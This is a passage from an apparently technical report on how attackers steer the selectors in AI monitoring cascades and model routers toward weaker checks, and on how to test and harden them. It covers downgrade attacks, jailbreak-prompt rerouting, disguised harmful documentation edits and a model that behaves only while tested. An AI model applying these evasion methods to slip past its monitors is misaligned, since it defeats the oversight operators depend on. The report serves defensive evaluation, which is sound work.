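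The strong check could even lose weight because it detects the harm. Suppose the reviewer in the documentation example detects that the server is unfamiliar, so its representation of the edit differs from its representation of the seven harmless neighbours. If α is 0.5, the classifier, with a local competence of 1 and a similarity of 0.9, gets a weight of 0.95, while the reviewer, with a local competence of 6/7 and a similarity of 0.4, gets 0.63. Nobody has tested this case, but it follows from the formula whenever only one check detects the harm.

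Results like these also depend on how well the attack suits the system. *Adversarial attacks for mixtures of classifiers* (2023) reports that researchers greatly overestimated the robustness of one mixture, a system that picks among several classifiers at random, because they tested it with an inadequate attack. VisionDES's robustness could be overestimated in the same way, since an attack on the whole system would have to include the encoder.

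### Misleading the selector and nothing else

Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked only the selector. Learning to defer means training a selector to send each input either to a model or to one of several experts. Their main experiment used simulated experts and pictures from 100 categories. Each expert was right 94% of the time on its own categories and mostly wrong on the rest. One expert was weak because it had only a few categories, and the attacker knew this.

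The attacker made small changes to a picture to influence where the selector sent it. Montreuil and colleagues assumed that the changes did not affect the experts' answers, so any loss of accuracy came from the selector's choices.

| Attacker's aim | Accuracy, ordinary selector | Accuracy, selector trained to resist attack |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 72.8% | 67.0% |
| Any wrong choice | 17.2% | 49.8% |
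| First expert | 54.4% | 62.4% |
| Second expert | 45.4% | 62.1% |
| Weak expert | 13.4% | 64.8% |

The attack in the last row is a downgrade in this report's sense. It did the most damage, even though every expert worked as well as before. Robust training prevented most of the loss but lowered the score on unaltered pictures by 5.8 points. The experiment doesn't show that a text selector would fail as badly. An attacker can change every pixel slightly without a person noticing, but has no equally fine way to adjust a sentence or a command. The selector in this experiment was also a trained network and did not look up neighbours.

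### Four routers that choose a language model

Most of the evidence on text comes from RouteLLM, an open-source project with four routers. Each router estimates the probability that a strong language model would answer a question better than a weak one, and compares the estimate with a threshold α:

send question q to the strong model if P(strong wins | q) ≥ α

The similarity-weighted router is the closest to a selector based on local competence. Its record holds past questions, each with a human judgement of which model gave the better answer. For a new question, the router measures how similar each past question is and fits two strength scores, ξ_strong and ξ_weak. The fit uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank competitors from the results of paired contests, and judgements on more similar questions count for more. The estimate is then:

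P(strong wins | q) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_weak − ξ_strong))

If similar past questions mostly favoured the strong model, ξ_strong is higher and so is the estimate. Unlike OLA, which counts neighbours equally, this rule weights past cases by similarity and compares two models directly. But an attacker can still change the estimate by changing which past questions look similar, much as in the documentation example.

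The other three routers learn from the same kind of data but don't look up similar questions after training. The matrix factorisation router learns a numerical description of each model, combines it with a numerical description of the question to predict how well that model would answer, and compares the predictions. The BERT router is a small language model trained to predict whether the strong model wins, the weak one wins or they tie. The language-model router uses a larger model, with about 8 billion parameters, to score how well the weak model would answer.

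Two teams have attacked these routers: Shafran and colleagues, and later Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*.

### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues call the part of a system that decides which language models to use its control plane, a term from networking. A control plane has integrity if adversarial queries cannot subvert its decisions. To make this precise, they define a policy that a series of decisions must satisfy. Their example limits cost:

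(queries sent to the strong model) / (all queries) ≤ ε

The attacker wins by making the system break its policy, which limits the fraction of queries sent to the strong model. Downgrading queries to the weak model lowers that fraction, so an attacker could steer every query there without breaking the policy.

A monitor needs a policy such as "the strong check runs on every harmful input". Its operator can't verify from routing logs alone that the policy is being followed, because the logs don't show which inputs were harmful. A dashboard that tracks only how often the strong check runs has the same limitation.

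### Near-total upgrades, uneven downgrades

Shafran and colleagues set the thresholds to send about half of all questions to the strong model. They then added a short piece of text to each question and recorded whether the router sent it to a different model. The table gives the percentage of questions that were rerouted when the attacker knew everything about the router.

| Router | Upgrades: open-ended | Upgrades: multiple-choice | Upgrades: maths | Downgrades: open-ended | Downgrades: multiple-choice | Downgrades: maths |
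|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 100 | 90 | 98 | 24 | 9 | 48 |
| Matrix factorisation | 100 | 78 | 100 | 67 | 77 | 78 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 29 | 50 | 80 |
| Language model | 73 | 95 | 94 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Upgrades worked in almost every setting. Text prepared against one router also worked on others, upgrading about 70% of questions on average when the attacker didn't know the target router. Results varied much more among commercial routers. The same texts upgraded 79% to 91% of eligible questions on Unify, but only 15% to 21% on NotDiamond in its main configuration.

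The success of downgrade attempts depended heavily on the router. Against the language-model router, the attempt backfired and moved 21% to 55% of the weak model's questions to the strong model.

The downgrade figures probably underestimate what a determined attacker could do. Shafran and colleagues designed their method for upgrades and only reversed its goal for this test, adding the same text to every question. When they tailored the text to each question, upgrade rates rose to between 96% and 100%, but they report no results for tailored downgrades.

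Zhang and colleagues later tested downgrades on the same routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral as the weak one. They used maths questions and 250 harmful prompts, made from 50 requests, each written plainly and with four published jailbreak methods. This table gives the percentage of the strong model's questions that moved to the weak one.

| Router | Maths, attacker sees scores | Maths, no access to router | Harmful prompts, attacker sees scores | Harmful prompts, no access to router |
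|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 71.4 | 17.8 | 44.8 | 10.2 |
| Matrix factorisation | 94.8 | 77.4 | 92.4 | 62.6 |
| BERT | 74.2 | 38.8 | 23.4 | 13.5 |
| Language model | 10.4 | 29.8 | 8.7 | 35.8 |

The "no access" columns understate what the attacker knew. To prepare the added text, Zhang and colleagues chose example questions using the same four routers they later attacked. An attacker who knew nothing about the target might do worse.

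Both teams found matrix factorisation generally the easiest to downgrade and the language-model router the hardest, at least when the attacker could see its scores. For the similarity-weighted router, an average fall of less than one percentage point in the estimated probability was enough to downgrade 71.4% of the strong model's maths questions. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold at the median estimate, and this router's medians were all between 0.22 and 0.23 on four very different sets of questions. If most estimates are that close to the threshold, a slight change will move many questions across it. The same could happen in a monitor whose selector gives most inputs nearly the same competence estimate.

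### When the downgraded request is harmful

Zhang and colleagues also counted how often the whole system gave a harmful answer. On their own, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 10.4% of the prompts and Mixtral to 76.0%.

| Router | Harmful answers before the attack | After, attacker sees scores | After, no access to router |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity-weighted | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Matrix factorisation | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
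| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Language model | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Before any attack, sending half the prompts to the weaker model, Mixtral, raised the rate of harmful answers from 10.4% to between 40% and 45% (first column). This is about what we would expect, since the average of the two models' separate rates is 43.2%. The most effective attack on a router added another 31 percentage points. For the other three routers, sending half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral raised the rate more than the attack did.

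In use, routers could send more than half of harmful prompts to the weak model. Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds on the harmful prompts themselves so that half would go to each model, while an operator would normally use ordinary traffic. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) reports that most requests in AdvBench, a collection of harmful instructions, went to the weak model, which complied with all the undisguised requests, while the strong model refused them all. An attacker may not need a disguise, because a short harmful request is often an easy question to answer and these routers were trained to predict which model answers better.

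This kind of attack may already have worked on a deployed system. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the security company Adversa AI that a short phrase made GPT-5's router send harmful requests to a weaker model, which answered them. Zhang and colleagues did not test the router themselves.

### Why downgrades are harder, and when they may not be

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between upgrade and downgrade attacks to the added text, which tends to make a question look more complex, especially if it contains rare or garbled words. A router is more likely to send a complex-looking question to the strong model, which helps upgrades and hinders downgrades. In two of their downgrade tests on the language-model router, the share of questions going to the weak model fell from 50% to 32.5% in one and 42.9% in the other.

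Another, simpler reason is probably that an attacker who wants an upgrade only has to add something difficult, whereas a downgrade requires hiding a difficulty that is still in the question.

But the complexity explanation applies mainly to garbled text. On the maths questions, adding readable text lowered the estimated chance of the strong model winning on all four routers. It also produced a higher downgrade rate than garbled text against the language-model router (29.8% compared with 10.4%).

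Shafran and colleagues had seen a similar effect by accident. They tried four plainly worded instructions meant to get queries routed to the strong model, which mostly failed. With each of the four, the matrix factorisation router instead sent the weak model every maths question it had been sending to the strong one.

The low downgrade rates for garbled text are weak evidence that a selector would resist an imitation of ordinary documentation. Such an imitation is readable, and a good one changes the whole input instead of adding something odd to it.

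Zhang and colleagues also suspect that difficult questions are easier to downgrade, because maths questions had the highest estimates on most routers and were downgraded most often. Shafran and colleagues found results that fit this pattern for three of the four routers. If the pattern held for monitors, the inputs that most need the strong check would be the easiest to steer away from it. However, the evidence comes from a single set of maths questions, and a monitor's selector might behave differently.

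### Perplexity filters and a trained detector

Garbled text is easy to spot by its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. In one test on the similarity-weighted router, Shafran and colleagues set a perplexity threshold that flagged 97% of the altered maths questions and 3% of the normal ones. When they made the added text more natural, the same threshold flagged none of the altered questions. Across ten such natural texts and all four routers, the filter did moderately better than guessing on maths questions and hardly better on the other two sets. The more natural texts still upgraded between 51% and 100% of eligible questions.

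Shafran and colleagues suggest rejecting a question the filter flags or sending it to the weak model, which makes sense when the attacker wants expensive answers. A monitor using the filter should instead send flagged inputs to the strong check, because sending them to the weak one would give the attacker the downgrade they want.

Zhang and colleagues trained a detector, also called RerouteGuard. It compares each new question with four known normal ones, predicts for each pair whether the two belong to the same category, and decides by majority vote. In their main tests, it detected nearly all the attacks, including the readable ones, all of which a perplexity filter missed. It took 0.009 seconds per question and raised false alarms on about 4% of genuinely complex questions.

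No adaptive attack succeeded against the detector when the attacker could see only the router's estimates and the detector's output. When attackers also had access to the detector's internal workings, they got past it and changed the router's choice 26% to 32% of the time. This second result is hard to interpret because the published formula for the attack seems to reward being detected. That may be only a notation error, since the attack partly worked.

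Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on attempted upgrades, which were simple questions with text added to make them look complex, and measured how many still reached the strong model. The detector may also recognise attempted downgrades, but they report no test of that. A complete imitation could be even harder to detect, because it has no added text and is written to resemble the normal examples that the detector uses for comparison.

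### From choosing a model to choosing a check

Zhang and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they measured a 44.8% downgrade rate for harmful prompts on the similarity-weighted router. Their test involved harmful inputs, a selector that relies on similar past cases, and a move to the weaker option. It differs from the documentation example because the router's record holds opinions about answers, and the attacker added text without trying to make the whole prompt resemble an easy one.

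The mechanism applies well to selectors for checks, which could use the same embeddings, similarity-weighted record and kind of threshold. An attacker could try to move such a selector's estimate in the same way. SafeRoute's selector is a small trained network, so the experiment by Montreuil and colleagues is probably the more relevant warning for it.

An attacker probably gains more by fooling a selector in a monitor than one that chooses between language models. Someone who gets a harmful question sent to a weak language model receives an answer from a less capable model. In a monitor, the same capable agent does the work whichever check runs, so the attacker gets a lighter inspection without any loss of quality.

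Router experiments also don't test the attacker's second task, getting past the weak check. Shafran and colleagues found that language models mostly ignored the added text and answered the question, but a classifier might flag the same text as strange.

Getting past both the selector and the check may also be harder than getting past either alone. Zhang and colleagues found that plain harmful requests and short, readable jailbreaks were easier to reroute than long jailbreak templates. Requests that one elaborate method wrapped in nested fictional scenes were almost never rerouted on the similarity-weighted and BERT routers. If an attacker needs one disguise for the check and another for the selector, the two may interfere with each other, though the altered install command needs only one.

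A typical monitor sets a high threshold for using its stronger check, which favours the attacker. The router experiments sent half of all questions to the strong model, while the cascades described earlier send about 5% to 10% of traffic to the stronger check. Suppose a selector's scores for ordinary inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a harmful input scores 97. The attacker has to lower that score by more than 47 points if the strong check gets the top half of inputs, but by just over two points if it gets only the top 5%.

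## Measuring how exposed a system is

A company has to measure how exposed its own system is, because there are no published figures for attacks that get past both a selector and its weak check.

### The miss rate of the whole system

Suppose every harmful input goes either to the weak check alone or to the strong check, whose verdict then decides. Let a be the share of harmful inputs that reach the weak check alone, m_w the share of those that the weak check misses, and m_s the share of the others that the strong check misses. Out of N harmful inputs, a × N × m_w get past the weak check and (1 − a) × N × m_s get past the strong one. Adding the two and dividing by N gives the miss rate of the whole system:

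M = a × m_w + (1 − a) × m_s

Suppose a weak check misses 40% of harmful inputs and a strong check misses 2%. If a, the share of harmful inputs that reach the weak check alone, is 5%, then M, the share missed overall, is 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 3.9%. If attackers learn to imitate easy inputs and a rises to 90%, M rises to 36.2%, although neither check has become worse. A random audit lowers a because it sends some easy-looking inputs to the strong check.

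The table shows M for three values of m_w, with m_s at 2% throughout.

| Share reaching the weak check alone | Weak check misses 10% | Weak check misses 40% | Weak check misses 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 6.0% | 21.0% | 36.0% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 36.2% | 63.2% |

The quality of the weak check matters most when attackers succeed in imitating easy inputs. When only the weak check examines an input, but few of those inputs are harmful, its quality hardly affects M, so a company can run a poor weak check for years without noticing.

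For this reason, evaluators must measure m_w on imitations, not on past attacks. Suppose the classifier missed 10% of past attacks but misses 40% of harmful edits that look like ordinary documentation. An evaluator who used the old figure with a = 90% would report an overall miss rate of 9.2%, about a quarter of the true rate. The old figure can also be too high, if the disguise adds something odd that the classifier flags. Evaluators should measure a on imitations too, since the share of past attacks that looked easy is a poor guide to how often attacks designed to look easy will do so.

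In a cascade where a low score from the weak check counts as a pass, m_w is 100% by definition, and a is the share of harmful inputs that score below the threshold. If 40% of disguised attacks score below it, M is 41.2%.

### Five harmful inputs in a thousand

The company might try to estimate m_w from the selector's record. Suppose a region of the record holds 1,000 past inputs, five of them harmful. If the weak check caught three of the five and raised no false alarms, it was right on 998 inputs, so its accuracy is 99.8% but its detection rate is 60%.

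A check that passed everything would have scored 99.5% on the same inputs, so an accuracy threshold of 99% would accept it too. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, make a similar complaint about research on detecting manipulated images. They recommend reporting detection and false-alarm rates separately, and at least the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate.

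Even the 60% detection rate is a rough estimate, since three catches out of five give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%. Estimating the rate to within ten percentage points would take about 92 harmful inputs. At five harmful inputs per thousand, that would require more than 18,000 correctly labelled past inputs from the region, and the result would still describe only past attacks. The company therefore has to create the imitations itself.

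### Fixed attacks make defences look strong

The cheapest test reuses attacks that somebody has already written. Researchers have found again and again that such tests flatter a defence.

One of the ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner examined caught 98% of manipulated images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about it. They then wrote an attack to fool the classifier and the detector together. It succeeded every time, and the images needed only about 10% more distortion than before. All ten methods failed against attacks designed for them, though a few forced the attacker to make noticeably larger changes.

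*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still got past all thirteen of the recent defences they chose, most of which had come with such a test. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. An evaluator would make the same mistake by taking the added text from a router experiment and trying it unchanged on a documentation selector.

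In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences that protect language models against jailbreaks and planted instructions. Most of the defences' original papers had reported near-zero attack success. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Against two defences that reword the model's instructions, the success rate rose from about 1% with a standard set of attacks to over 95% with tuned ones. Against a defence that trains the model on known attacks, it rose from 2% to 96%.

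Nasr and colleagues' results for filters matter most here, because filters often serve as the weak check in a monitor. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of the tuned attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. However, the attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which an outside user of a monitored system normally can't. Nasr and colleagues also wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so they chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work and gave it plenty of computing power. A company also needs to know how much effort it takes to break the defence.

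The gap has also appeared in other tests. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an agent that followed planted instructions 11% of the time under the strongest existing attack and 81% under the strongest new one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that fixed attacks had low success rates against some defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against the same defences. The fixed tests used 420 cases, while the adaptive tests used 40 from a subset already known to be vulnerable, so part of that gap may come from the choice of cases.

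None of these defences chose its checks input by input, so the results don't show how exposed any particular selector is. They are still a reason to distrust fixed tests, including the one for SAGE, where Chen and colleagues generated all 36 attacked datasets in advance.

### Fixing the system and the attacker

To test the whole system, evaluators first freeze it by copying the record, features, thresholds and checks as they stand on one day. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), work on an adaptive attack begins only once the defence is completely specified. For a selector, that specification includes the record, because every new entry can change which neighbours an input gets. The evaluators keep everything that would run in normal use switched on, including random audits and install-time tests.

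Next, they write down what the attacker knows. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model: full knowledge of its internals, sight of its scores, and sight of its final output only. A selector needs a few more entries:

- which features the selector uses, and how it weighs them
- which kinds of input the record treats as easy
- whether the attacker can tell which check ran, for instance from how long the answer took
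- how many attempts the attacker gets, and what each refusal reveals

Carlini and Wagner suggest a testing order that saves work. Evaluators first try an attacker who ignores the defence, then one who knows everything about it. They need to test an attacker with partial knowledge only if the first fails and the second succeeds. In principle, an attacker with partial knowledge can't succeed where one with full knowledge fails.

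That reasoning depends on whether the informed attack is a good one. One of the ten detectors still caught 60% of the manipulated images in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt. They worked out why the attack had stalled, changed what it optimised, and succeeded 98% of the time. An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have reported a fairly strong defence.

Knowing how a defence works doesn't always help an attacker much. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested relies on a hidden second run of the model. Their automated search beat it 76% of the time without information about that run and 95% of the time with full information. A company that hopes to protect its selector by keeping the design secret should first test it against attackers who know the design and attackers who don't.

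An attacker's number of attempts can matter as much as their knowledge. When CAISI repeated each of five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The average must have combined attacks that worked easily with some that hardly ever did, because 25 independent attempts with a 57% chance each would almost always include a success. For a monitor with M at 3.9%, 25 independent attempts would get at least one harmful input through 63% of the time.

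### Building inputs that stay harmful

The evaluators then choose the attacker's goals. They should list several, because Wagner and Soto got past pH only after changing their goal. For the coding agent, these might include installing a package from an unapproved server, exposing a credential and weakening a security setting.

For each goal, they start from an edit that they can confirm is harmful by observing its effects. For the installation page, they can run the command in isolation, with a company-controlled server in place of the attacker's. They then rewrite the edit to resemble inputs that the selector treats as easy, and run the command again. If the edit no longer contacts the server, it is no longer harmful and can't count as a success, even if it gets past the defence.

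Checking an attack's effects is a safer way to confirm harm than asking a language model to rate the text. Nasr and colleagues found automatic raters unreliable because an attack that fools a defence can also fool the rater. They checked their successful attacks by hand.

The evaluators should develop their disguises on one set of tasks and measure them on another. Otherwise they may find only a few edits that happen to fit gaps in the record. CAISI developed its attacks on a random sample of tasks from a simulated workplace and measured the 81% on tasks it had held back. The same attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, including a bank. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluations, recommends testing a defence with held-out attacks, to see whether it generalises, and also with new attacks developed against it, which can reveal weaknesses that the defence itself introduced.

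People should write some of the disguises. In the cases where Nasr and colleagues compared automated search with human testers, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the testers, as a group, succeeded every time. The testers came from a competition with over 500 participants, so a company's two or three testers shouldn't expect to match that result.

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, also from CAISI, covers a later competition in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, though some failed far more often than others. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was not true. If the same holds for selectors, a small team of testers should develop its disguises against the strictest version of the selector it has.

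### Counting a success

For each input, evaluators have to record whether it is still harmful, whether it was sent only to the weak check, and whether it got past that check, because they can't work out from separate totals how many inputs met all three conditions. Designers of red-teaming competitions have begun to score attacks in a similar way. A competition with 13 models required participants to hijack an agent and also keep the user from noticing (Dziemian, 2026).

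Suppose the company's testers write 400 disguised edits, run them, and find that 320 are still harmful. The selector sends 240 of the 320 to the classifier alone, and the classifier passes 96. The other 80 go to the reviewer, which passes two. So a is 75%, m_w is 40%, m_s is 2.5%, and M is 98 out of 320, or 30.6%. The attack that imitates easy inputs accounts for 96 of the 98.

The testers also run the reviewer afterwards on the 240 edits it had not checked, and it passes six. If the reviewer had checked every edit, eight harmful edits would have got through instead of 98, so most of the failures happened because the selector did not send the edits to the reviewer.

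When testers try several disguises, they should judge each input by the disguise that worked best on it, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends for images. If two disguises each succeed on 30% of the inputs, with no overlap, the average success rate is 30%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 60%.

### Reporting by region

An overall rate can hide the region an attacker would choose. With a nearest-neighbour selector, each input has its own region of competence, so evaluators have to group the test inputs, for example by the kind of page most of their neighbours come from. The 320 harmful edits might divide as follows.

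| Kind of page | Harmful edits | Reached the classifier alone | Also got past it | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation | 80 | 72 | 54 | 67.5% |
| Configuration | 80 | 64 | 26 | 32.5% |
| Reference | 80 | 56 | 12 | 15.0% |
| Release notes | 80 | 48 | 4 | 5.0% |
| All | 320 | 240 | 96 | 30.0% |

An attacker who knows this will edit installation pages, and will succeed more than twice as often as the average suggests. The company could also fix this easily by sending all changes to installation pages to the reviewer. Severity matters too. CAISI points out that its 57% average covered both a harmless email and the theft of a user's files, and that even a low success rate for the theft would be serious.

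Dividing a test into regions leaves fewer inputs in each. With 80 edits, the 95% interval for installation pages runs from about 56% to 78%, which is narrow enough to act on. Much smaller groups can produce alarming or reassuring figures by chance. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, reports a 100% attack success rate for one agent in one category, counting only cases where the agent also completed its task. There were only three such cases, and the paper advises caution in interpreting the figure. Three successful attacks out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%.

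When testers compare many regions, the one with the highest rate is likely to look worse than it is, because part of that rate will be due to luck. Testers can correct for this by writing a fresh set of edits for that region, testing it again and reporting the second result.

### Why separate rates mislead

Testing the selector and the weak check separately doesn't show how often an attack defeats both. Suppose the team that owns the selector finds that disguises cause a downgrade 50% of the time, and the team that owns the weak check finds that it misses 40% of the same harmful inputs. The share of inputs that are both downgraded and missed could be anything from 0% to 40%.

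Take 100 disguised edits. The selector sends 50 to the classifier alone, and the classifier would pass 40 of the 100 if it ran on all of them. If those 40 are all among the 50, then 40 edits get through. If they are all among the other 50, which go to the reviewer, none gets past the classifier alone. Multiplying the two rates gives 20%, which is correct only if the two outcomes are unrelated. They probably are related, since the selector and the weak check often read the same text. In general, for a downgrade rate d and a miss rate m:

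max(0, d + m − 1) ≤ joint rate ≤ min(d, m)

The range of possible joint rates is narrower when either rate is close to 0% or 100%. With a downgrade rate of 90% and a miss rate of 40%, the joint rate must lie between 30% and 40%.

Even this range may be wrong if the two teams use different test inputs. A miss rate measured on past attacks does not limit how many imitations the weak check will miss. If the inputs are the same, a single miss rate at least gives an upper limit on the harm that reaches the end of the system. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) uses the rate at which attacks get past its guard model in this way.

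### When no attack succeeds

After a repair, the testers may find that none of their disguises works. That doesn't mean the success rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an attack never succeeds in 300 trials, the statistical rule of three puts its true success rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives upper limits of 0.57% for 520 trials with no successes and 0.14% for 2,100. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts on average has a 59% chance of never succeeding in 520 trials.

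The rule also works for each region separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, applies it to age and gender groups. But if the 300 trials are split equally among ten regions, the limit for each is about 10%. To be 95% confident in all ten limits at once, the company would have to raise each to about 16%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) makes the same point about any fixed testing budget. A company that can't run hundreds of trials in every region should concentrate them where a miss would do the most damage.

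The trials also have to be independent, and a skilled tester's attempts are not. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred inputs, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial. Counted that way, a single failed campaign of 100 attempts gives an upper limit of 95%, whereas applying the rule of three to the individual attempts would give 3%. Five failed campaigns by different testers, each starting from scratch, lower the limit to about 45%.

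Variants of a template cause a milder version of this problem. Kaur's correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (c − 1) × ρ, where c is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 25 variants per template and ρ at 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 300 edits count as about 88 independent ones and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 3.4%. This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the clustering for the published figure.

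Even a correctly calculated limit covers only the attack that the testers tried. Three hundred failures show that this way of disguising edits rarely works for testers with this knowledge, but they don't limit how often a disguise that nobody thought of would work. Nasr and colleagues conclude that experiments can fail to break a defence but can't prove it robust. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives medical reviewers the rule of three, also tells them to check how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before accepting that it found none.

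The company can check how thorough its testers are by giving them a selector it knows to be weak, such as one whose record contains no harmful documentation edits. If they can't get past that one, their failure against the real selector means little. Kaur shows how much a failed campaign should lower the odds that a system is weak. If the campaign would break a weak system 90% of the time and a sound one 10% of the time, a failure cuts those odds to a ninth of their earlier value. If it would instead break a sound system 85% of the time, a failure cuts them by only a third.

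A published result needs to describe the test as well as give a percentage. For example, it might say that testers who knew the features and thresholds independently wrote 300 edits to installation pages, with 25 attempts at each, and that none succeeded, giving an upper limit of 1% on the success rate.

The result also applies only to the time of the test. Singh proves that no assessment can rule out an attacker who behaves normally until the assessment is over and keeps access afterwards. A misaligned model that can tell when it is under test might do this. The selector also changes even if nobody attacks it, because every new entry in the record can make some kind of input look easier. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes a check, a feature or a threshold, and at regular intervals in between.

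## Changing the rule that selects the checks

In the documentation test, 98 of 320 harmful edits got through, and the reviewer would have stopped 90 of those if it had run. A better classifier would help, but the company can gain more by changing the rule that decides when the reviewer runs. It can do this in several ways, but an attacker can try to get around each one.

### A minimum set of checks

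The simplest change is to let the selector add checks but never remove any from a fixed minimum set. If B is the minimum set and A(x) is what the selector adds for input x, then:

checks run on x = B ∪ A(x)

If a flag from any check blocks the input, the monitor can't miss more than B alone would, even if an attacker controls the selector completely. To know the worst case, an evaluator then needs only B's miss rate on imitations. This guarantee fails if the monitor averages scores or counts votes, because the added checks can then override a flag from the minimum set.

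How much the set protects depends on which checks it contains. In the earlier example, 90% of imitations reach only a classifier that misses 40% of them, and the system misses 36.2% of all imitations. Suppose the company adds a test that compares install commands with a list of approved servers, and the test catches 85% of the edits that the classifier misses. Then 6% of imitations get past both, and the system misses at most 5.6% of all imitations.

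A second text classifier might achieve much less, because disguises that fool one weak check may also fool another. A designer should look for checks that examine different things, such as activations, text and effects.

Running more checks on every input need not take much computing if the checks are well chosen. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. Their production cascade used about 2% of the extra computing of an earlier system that ran its classifier on everything. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* cites an earlier cascade that kept most of a language model's performance while using little more computing than the probe alone. But the probe is the only check that such a cascade runs on every input.

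False alarms are a more serious objection. If three checks each wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless changes, up to 30 of 10,000 changes a month will be wrongly blocked. The company can reduce this by sending flagged changes to the reviewer instead of blocking them, though the reviewer will wrongly clear a few harmful ones. The company could also add a detector of manipulated inputs, like the one that Zhang and colleagues trained, and send the changes it flags to the reviewer too.

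The required checks must also still apply when one of them is overloaded. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) describes load tests with 26 unexpected model-call errors in 151 attempts. When the last model in a cascade failed, the cascade could return an earlier answer that it had already rejected. If a monitor had this fault, an attacker could send the reviewer so many difficult but harmless changes that it timed out, and the monitor would fall back on the result of a weaker check. If a required check doesn't finish, the action should wait.

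If the minimum set of checks is sound, the attacker again faces a fixed defence. This is an improvement, but Nasr and colleagues used tuned attacks to beat most of the fixed defences they tested.

### Choosing by potential harm

A selector that goes by apparent difficulty asks how likely the weak check is to be wrong. It could instead ask how much damage a mistake would do. Let p be the probability that an input is harmful, m_w and m_s the miss rates of the weak and strong checks, L the loss from a harmful input that gets through, and c the extra cost of using the strong check. The strong check is worth running if:

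p × (m_w − m_s) × L > c

Suppose a strong check costs 5 cents per edit and reduces the share of harmful edits missed from 40% to 2%. If an edit could make readers install a malicious package, at a loss of $10,000, the check is worth its cost when more than one such edit in 76,000 is harmful. If the worst outcome is a confused reader, at a loss of $50, the threshold is one in 380. A disguise lowers the selector's estimate of p, the probability that an edit is harmful, but usually has little effect on L, the possible loss. When L is large enough, the strong check is worth running at any plausible p, so the selector doesn't have to rely on an estimate that an attacker could manipulate.

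Elbakoury and colleagues report that most production routers handle risk with a fixed rule that sends certain kinds of question to the strongest model, whatever their estimated difficulty. They also show why a target for average quality can't replace the rule. If a cheap model is right on 99% of questions and all its errors concern one type of medication interaction, sending it every question meets a 99% target but fails every patient who asks about that interaction.

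Adding a penalty for poor quality may not help either. In an example from Elbakoury and colleagues, the cheap model costs $0.0006 per question and falls 0.001 short of the required quality, while the strong model costs $0.015 and meets it. A penalty of $2 per unit of quality raises the cheap model's total to only $0.0026, so the router still chooses it. They conclude that a mandatory check should be written as a restriction. Their algebraic argument doesn't consider an attacker, but a restriction also holds under attack as long as the attacker can't change an input's category.

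When an agent takes an action itself, the permissions the action needs are a reasonable guide to L, provided the agent starts with few permissions. Permissions don't help estimate L for the harmful documentation edit, so a selector for documentation should look for text that will have an effect later, such as commands people will run and settings programs will load.

Based on the earlier test results, if all edits to installation and configuration pages went to the reviewer, which misses 2.5% of the harmful ones, about 21 of the 320 harmful edits would get through instead of 98. An attacker who learned of the rule would move to reference pages, where 15% of attempts got past the classifier alone, compared with 67.5% on installation pages before the change. If 1,200 of the 8,100 changes a month that had gone to the classifier alone are edits to installation and configuration pages, the reviewer's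 monthly load rises from 1,500 changes to 2,700.

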